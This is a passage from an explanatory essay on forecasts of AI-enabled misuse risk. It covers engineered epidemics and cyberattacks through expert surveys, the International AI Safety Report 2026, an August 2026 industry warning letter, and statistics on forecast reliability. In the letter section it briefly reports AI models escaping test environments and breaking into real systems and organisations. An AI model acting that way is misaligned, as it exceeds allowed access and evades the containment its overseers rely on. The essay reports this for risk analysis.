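Suppose an expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of matching the virologists in time, and put the risk at 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI did match them. Those estimates would imply a risk of about 0.17 percent if it did not. An expert who underestimated AI's chance of matching the virologists would, by their own reasoning, also have underestimated the overall risk.

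A later FRI survey suggests that the risk is still below 1.5 percent a year, even though the condition has been met. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists. The median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3 percent. These were not the people surveyed earlier, and some may not have known about o3's result. But when experts imagine an AI that can pass a hard test, they may picture one that is better at everything else too, and then find the real one less impressive.

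### Mistakes in both directions

The later survey also asked people to predict the results of the Active Site laboratory trial, in which AI did not detectably help novices complete the core tasks.

| | Web only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

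Every group of forecasters expected AI to help more than it did. Virologists were the least accurate, even though they know the work best. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test and overestimated how well people using it would do in a laboratory. These errors bias estimates of the danger in opposite directions, so raising or lowering all the forecasts would not correct both.

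After Parry and colleagues told the participants the trial's results, 65 of them estimated the epidemic risk again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The results had surprised most of them, but the median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 25 percent of novices succeeding with AI and 5 percent without it, participants gave a median estimate of 0.7 percent. They thought such a result unlikely soon, and expected the AI group's success rate to be 7 percent in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in 2030.

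The answers behind these medians varied widely. In the first round, the middle half ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, or from one expected epidemic of this kind every 20,000 years to one every century.

### What AI researchers worry about

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers, measured concern rather than probability. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 percent of those invited took part. People who worry about AI might have been more likely to respond, but the researchers took steps to reduce and measure that bias.

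In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, with engineered viruses as the example. That was less than the 86 percent for false information and the same as for authoritarian rulers using AI to control people. The survey can't show whether respondents thought dangerous groups making such tools was likely, or unlikely but terrible.

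The results were very different in a survey that asked researchers to name their single greatest worry, reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Malicious use came up in 11 percent of answers and misuse in 10 percent, ahead of misinformation at 9 percent and human extinction at 3 percent. The answers were so varied that 11 percent was among the highest figures. Together, the surveys suggest that most AI researchers take misuse seriously when asked about it, but that only about a fifth would name it first.

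Neither result is strong evidence about weapons. AI researchers know how fast models improve, but few of them have grown a virus, studied a terrorist group or run a power station.

### Forecasts from 2026

In late 2025, 272 AI experts judged 24 risks for a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). On average, they put the chance that weapons and cyberattacks involving AI would do catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21 percent if organisations and governments added no new precautions, and at 12 percent if they took practical, cost-effective ones. Twenty-seven percent of the experts chose this risk as a top concern, more than chose any other.

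If the yearly risk stays constant, a 21 percent chance over five years is about 4.6 percent a year, much higher than the estimates for epidemics.

| Forecast | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3 percent; 1.5 percent if AI matches virologists |
| Righetti | Epidemic from a lone attacker or very small group, with more than 10,000 deaths | 0.15 percent; 1.0 percent with AI coaching |
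| Righetti's eleven reviewers | The same | 0.1 percent; 0.6 percent with AI coaching |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks | About 4.6 percent |

Much of the gap comes from the definitions. The Delphi study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The category ranged from malicious software to autonomous weapons and nuclear bombs, and it included use by states. A single destructive computer worm could therefore qualify without killing anyone. The thresholds for deaths and financial losses are also far apart. Righetti's figures imply a value of $8 million per death, which would make a million deaths worth $8 trillion, 80 times the financial threshold.

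Another reason for caution is that the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, even with precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 71 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for the combined chance. They also describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, not as real-world frequencies. Still, the experts may not be distinguishing well between unlikely and very unlikely events if they give every risk at least 5 percent, so their ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than their percentages.

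National security professionals put misuse first too. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July, most with experience in the US government. Seventy-two percent placed misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to the United States. Ninety percent rated AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws a high or critical risk, and respondents expected attackers to benefit before defenders. They also warned that AI was lowering the barriers to chemical and biological weapons faster than defences could improve.

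The survey closed shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests, so those disclosures can't explain the level of concern. But "adversaries" include rival states, and respondents also worried about losing America's technological lead. Neither the survey nor the Delphi study gives a separate probability for AI-aided terrorism with guns and bombs, which most of the recorded plots involve.

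### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The most authoritative synthesis, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gives a more careful account. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers to it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, led the writing, and the independent experts had full control over the content.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report's evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, where criminals already use AI. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* summarises the finding that models can write harmful code and discover flaws that criminals can exploit. The evidence is weaker for attacks without human help. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the judgement that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long,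 multi-stage attack sequences". The systems lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors.

For biological and chemical weapons, the International AI Safety Report 2026 relies on tests, in which models can write laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments. But according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found substantial uncertainty about how much this adds to the real danger, because making such weapons involves practical barriers. Several companies, including Anthropic, strengthened their safeguards in 2025 as a precaution.

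The report came out in February, and its judgement about long cyberattacks was out of date by May, when a model completed two of the British government's simulated attacks from start to finish. Nobody has shown that AI can do the same on networks with alert defenders, so the report's caution still applies there. Its judgement about biology has held up better, since no trial has shown that novices with AI can complete the work more often than novices without it.

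### The companies' warning of August 2026

On 27 August more than 100 companies signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. It predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and names hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported this as a warning that organisations had only months to prepare. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, links the letter to concern about AI models that had escaped from test environments and breached several organisations.

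The letter is mostly a list of requests. It asks organisations to fix their worst weaknesses first, and to protect equipment in other ways if they can't update it without interrupting a service. It asks governments to pay for defence at essential services that lack staff or money, and AI developers to give defenders at these services access to capable models, funding and practical help.

The letter's forecast is hard to score because it gives no probability, number of attacks or exact date. Events since then partly support it. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which fits "more widespread", but those attacks all used known weaknesses, so they are poor evidence for "more sophisticated". The letter did not predict a catastrophe, and none has happened.

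The signatories include technology companies, banks, insurers and security vendors, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026), and their interests differ. Vendors sell more when customers are afraid, and AI developers would gain if it became accepted that every hospital needs AI to defend itself. But the developers also admitted that products like theirs would help attackers, which invites regulation. Banks mostly stand to lose from attacks. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told CPO Magazine that many of the signatories make billions of dollars from the security community and should have done much more to help it. He was criticizing how little they offered, which has no bearing on whether their prediction is right.

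### How an earlier forecast turned out

Experts have made similar predictions before. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) collected answers from 85 specialists, including former defence officials. Their median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years was 20 percent, and the average 29 percent. They put the chance of a major radiological attack at 40 percent. Lugar, a US senator, put the combined risk of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction as high as 70 percent.

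No nuclear attack or major radiological attack took place in those ten years. A major chemical attack took place in Syria in 2013, but a government carried it out during a civil war, whereas the survey was designed largely around fear of terrorists.

As the first five years were ending, Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, remarked that the worst had not happened and that 2010 would have to be terrible for the five-year estimates to be valid. The blog made the common mistake of treating a quiet five years as strong evidence against such estimates. Someone who gives an attack a 25 percent chance also thinks there is a 75 percent chance that none will happen.

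The problem is much worse for tiny probabilities. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 1.5 percent. Each year without an epidemic favours the lower estimate by

0.997 ÷ 0.985 ≈ 1.012

After ten years without such a disaster, the evidence would favour the lower estimate by only 1.13 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 250 such years, and AI would keep changing every year. Researchers can score forecasters on related questions that are settled sooner, as FRI did with the laboratory trial, but skill at those questions may not carry over to predicting disasters.

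### Why agreement can mislead

In several of the forecasts, AI raises the risk of an epidemic about five- to sevenfold, and almost every group of experts puts misuse near the top of its list. But some of the same people worked on several of these studies. Righetti built his own model and co-wrote the FRI study. Bridget Williams led the FRI study, helped run the survey of Righetti's reviewers and co-wrote the national security survey. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, that survey's lead author, also co-wrote the Delphi study. This overlap isn't improper in such a small field, but it means the results can't count as separate confirmations. Righetti's reviewers had also read his report, so his numbers may have influenced theirs.

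Even strangers can share their mistakes if they have read the same few papers. Statisticians estimate how many independent opinions a group is worth with

independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

where n is the number of people. If the errors of 46 experts had a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure, the group would be worth about two independent opinions. At 0.1 it would be worth about eight. Adding more experts of the same kind would help very little.

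Experts' own interests may bias their answers. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collected reactions to Lugar's survey, including a Wall Street Journal article arguing that arms experts naturally overstate risk because it makes their expertise more valuable. Sponsors may also want alarming results. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, paid for the national security survey. None of this shows that the answers are wrong. The trial forecasts fit the suspicion of self-interest only partly, because superforecasters, who have no biosecurity careers to protect, also expected AI to help more than it did.

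### Deciding before anyone is certain

The usual reply is that waiting for certainty is also a decision, and that proof would come too late if it came from an actual epidemic started with AI's help. Righetti accepts that people will probably have to make major decisions about AI under uncertainty that no research can remove, and sees forecasts as a way to expose the assumptions behind those decisions.

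Some decisions need only a rough estimate. In the FRI scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza, safeguards cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the smallest that counts, that reduction saves an expected 850 lives a year, worth about $6.8 billion at $8 million each. The scenario is far from what the laboratory trial found, but even if the true benefit were a hundred times smaller, it would be $68 million a year. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year is worth having on either estimate, so a government can adopt it before experts settle their dispute.

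Whether a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year is worth the money depends on which estimate is right. Baxter and colleagues quote the analyst Edieal Pinker, who made the same point about nuclear attacks in 2005. Most of Lugar's experts put the chance of an attack between 10 and 50 percent, and the top of that range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for measures that are cheap and for those that would also hinder attackers who don't use AI, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.
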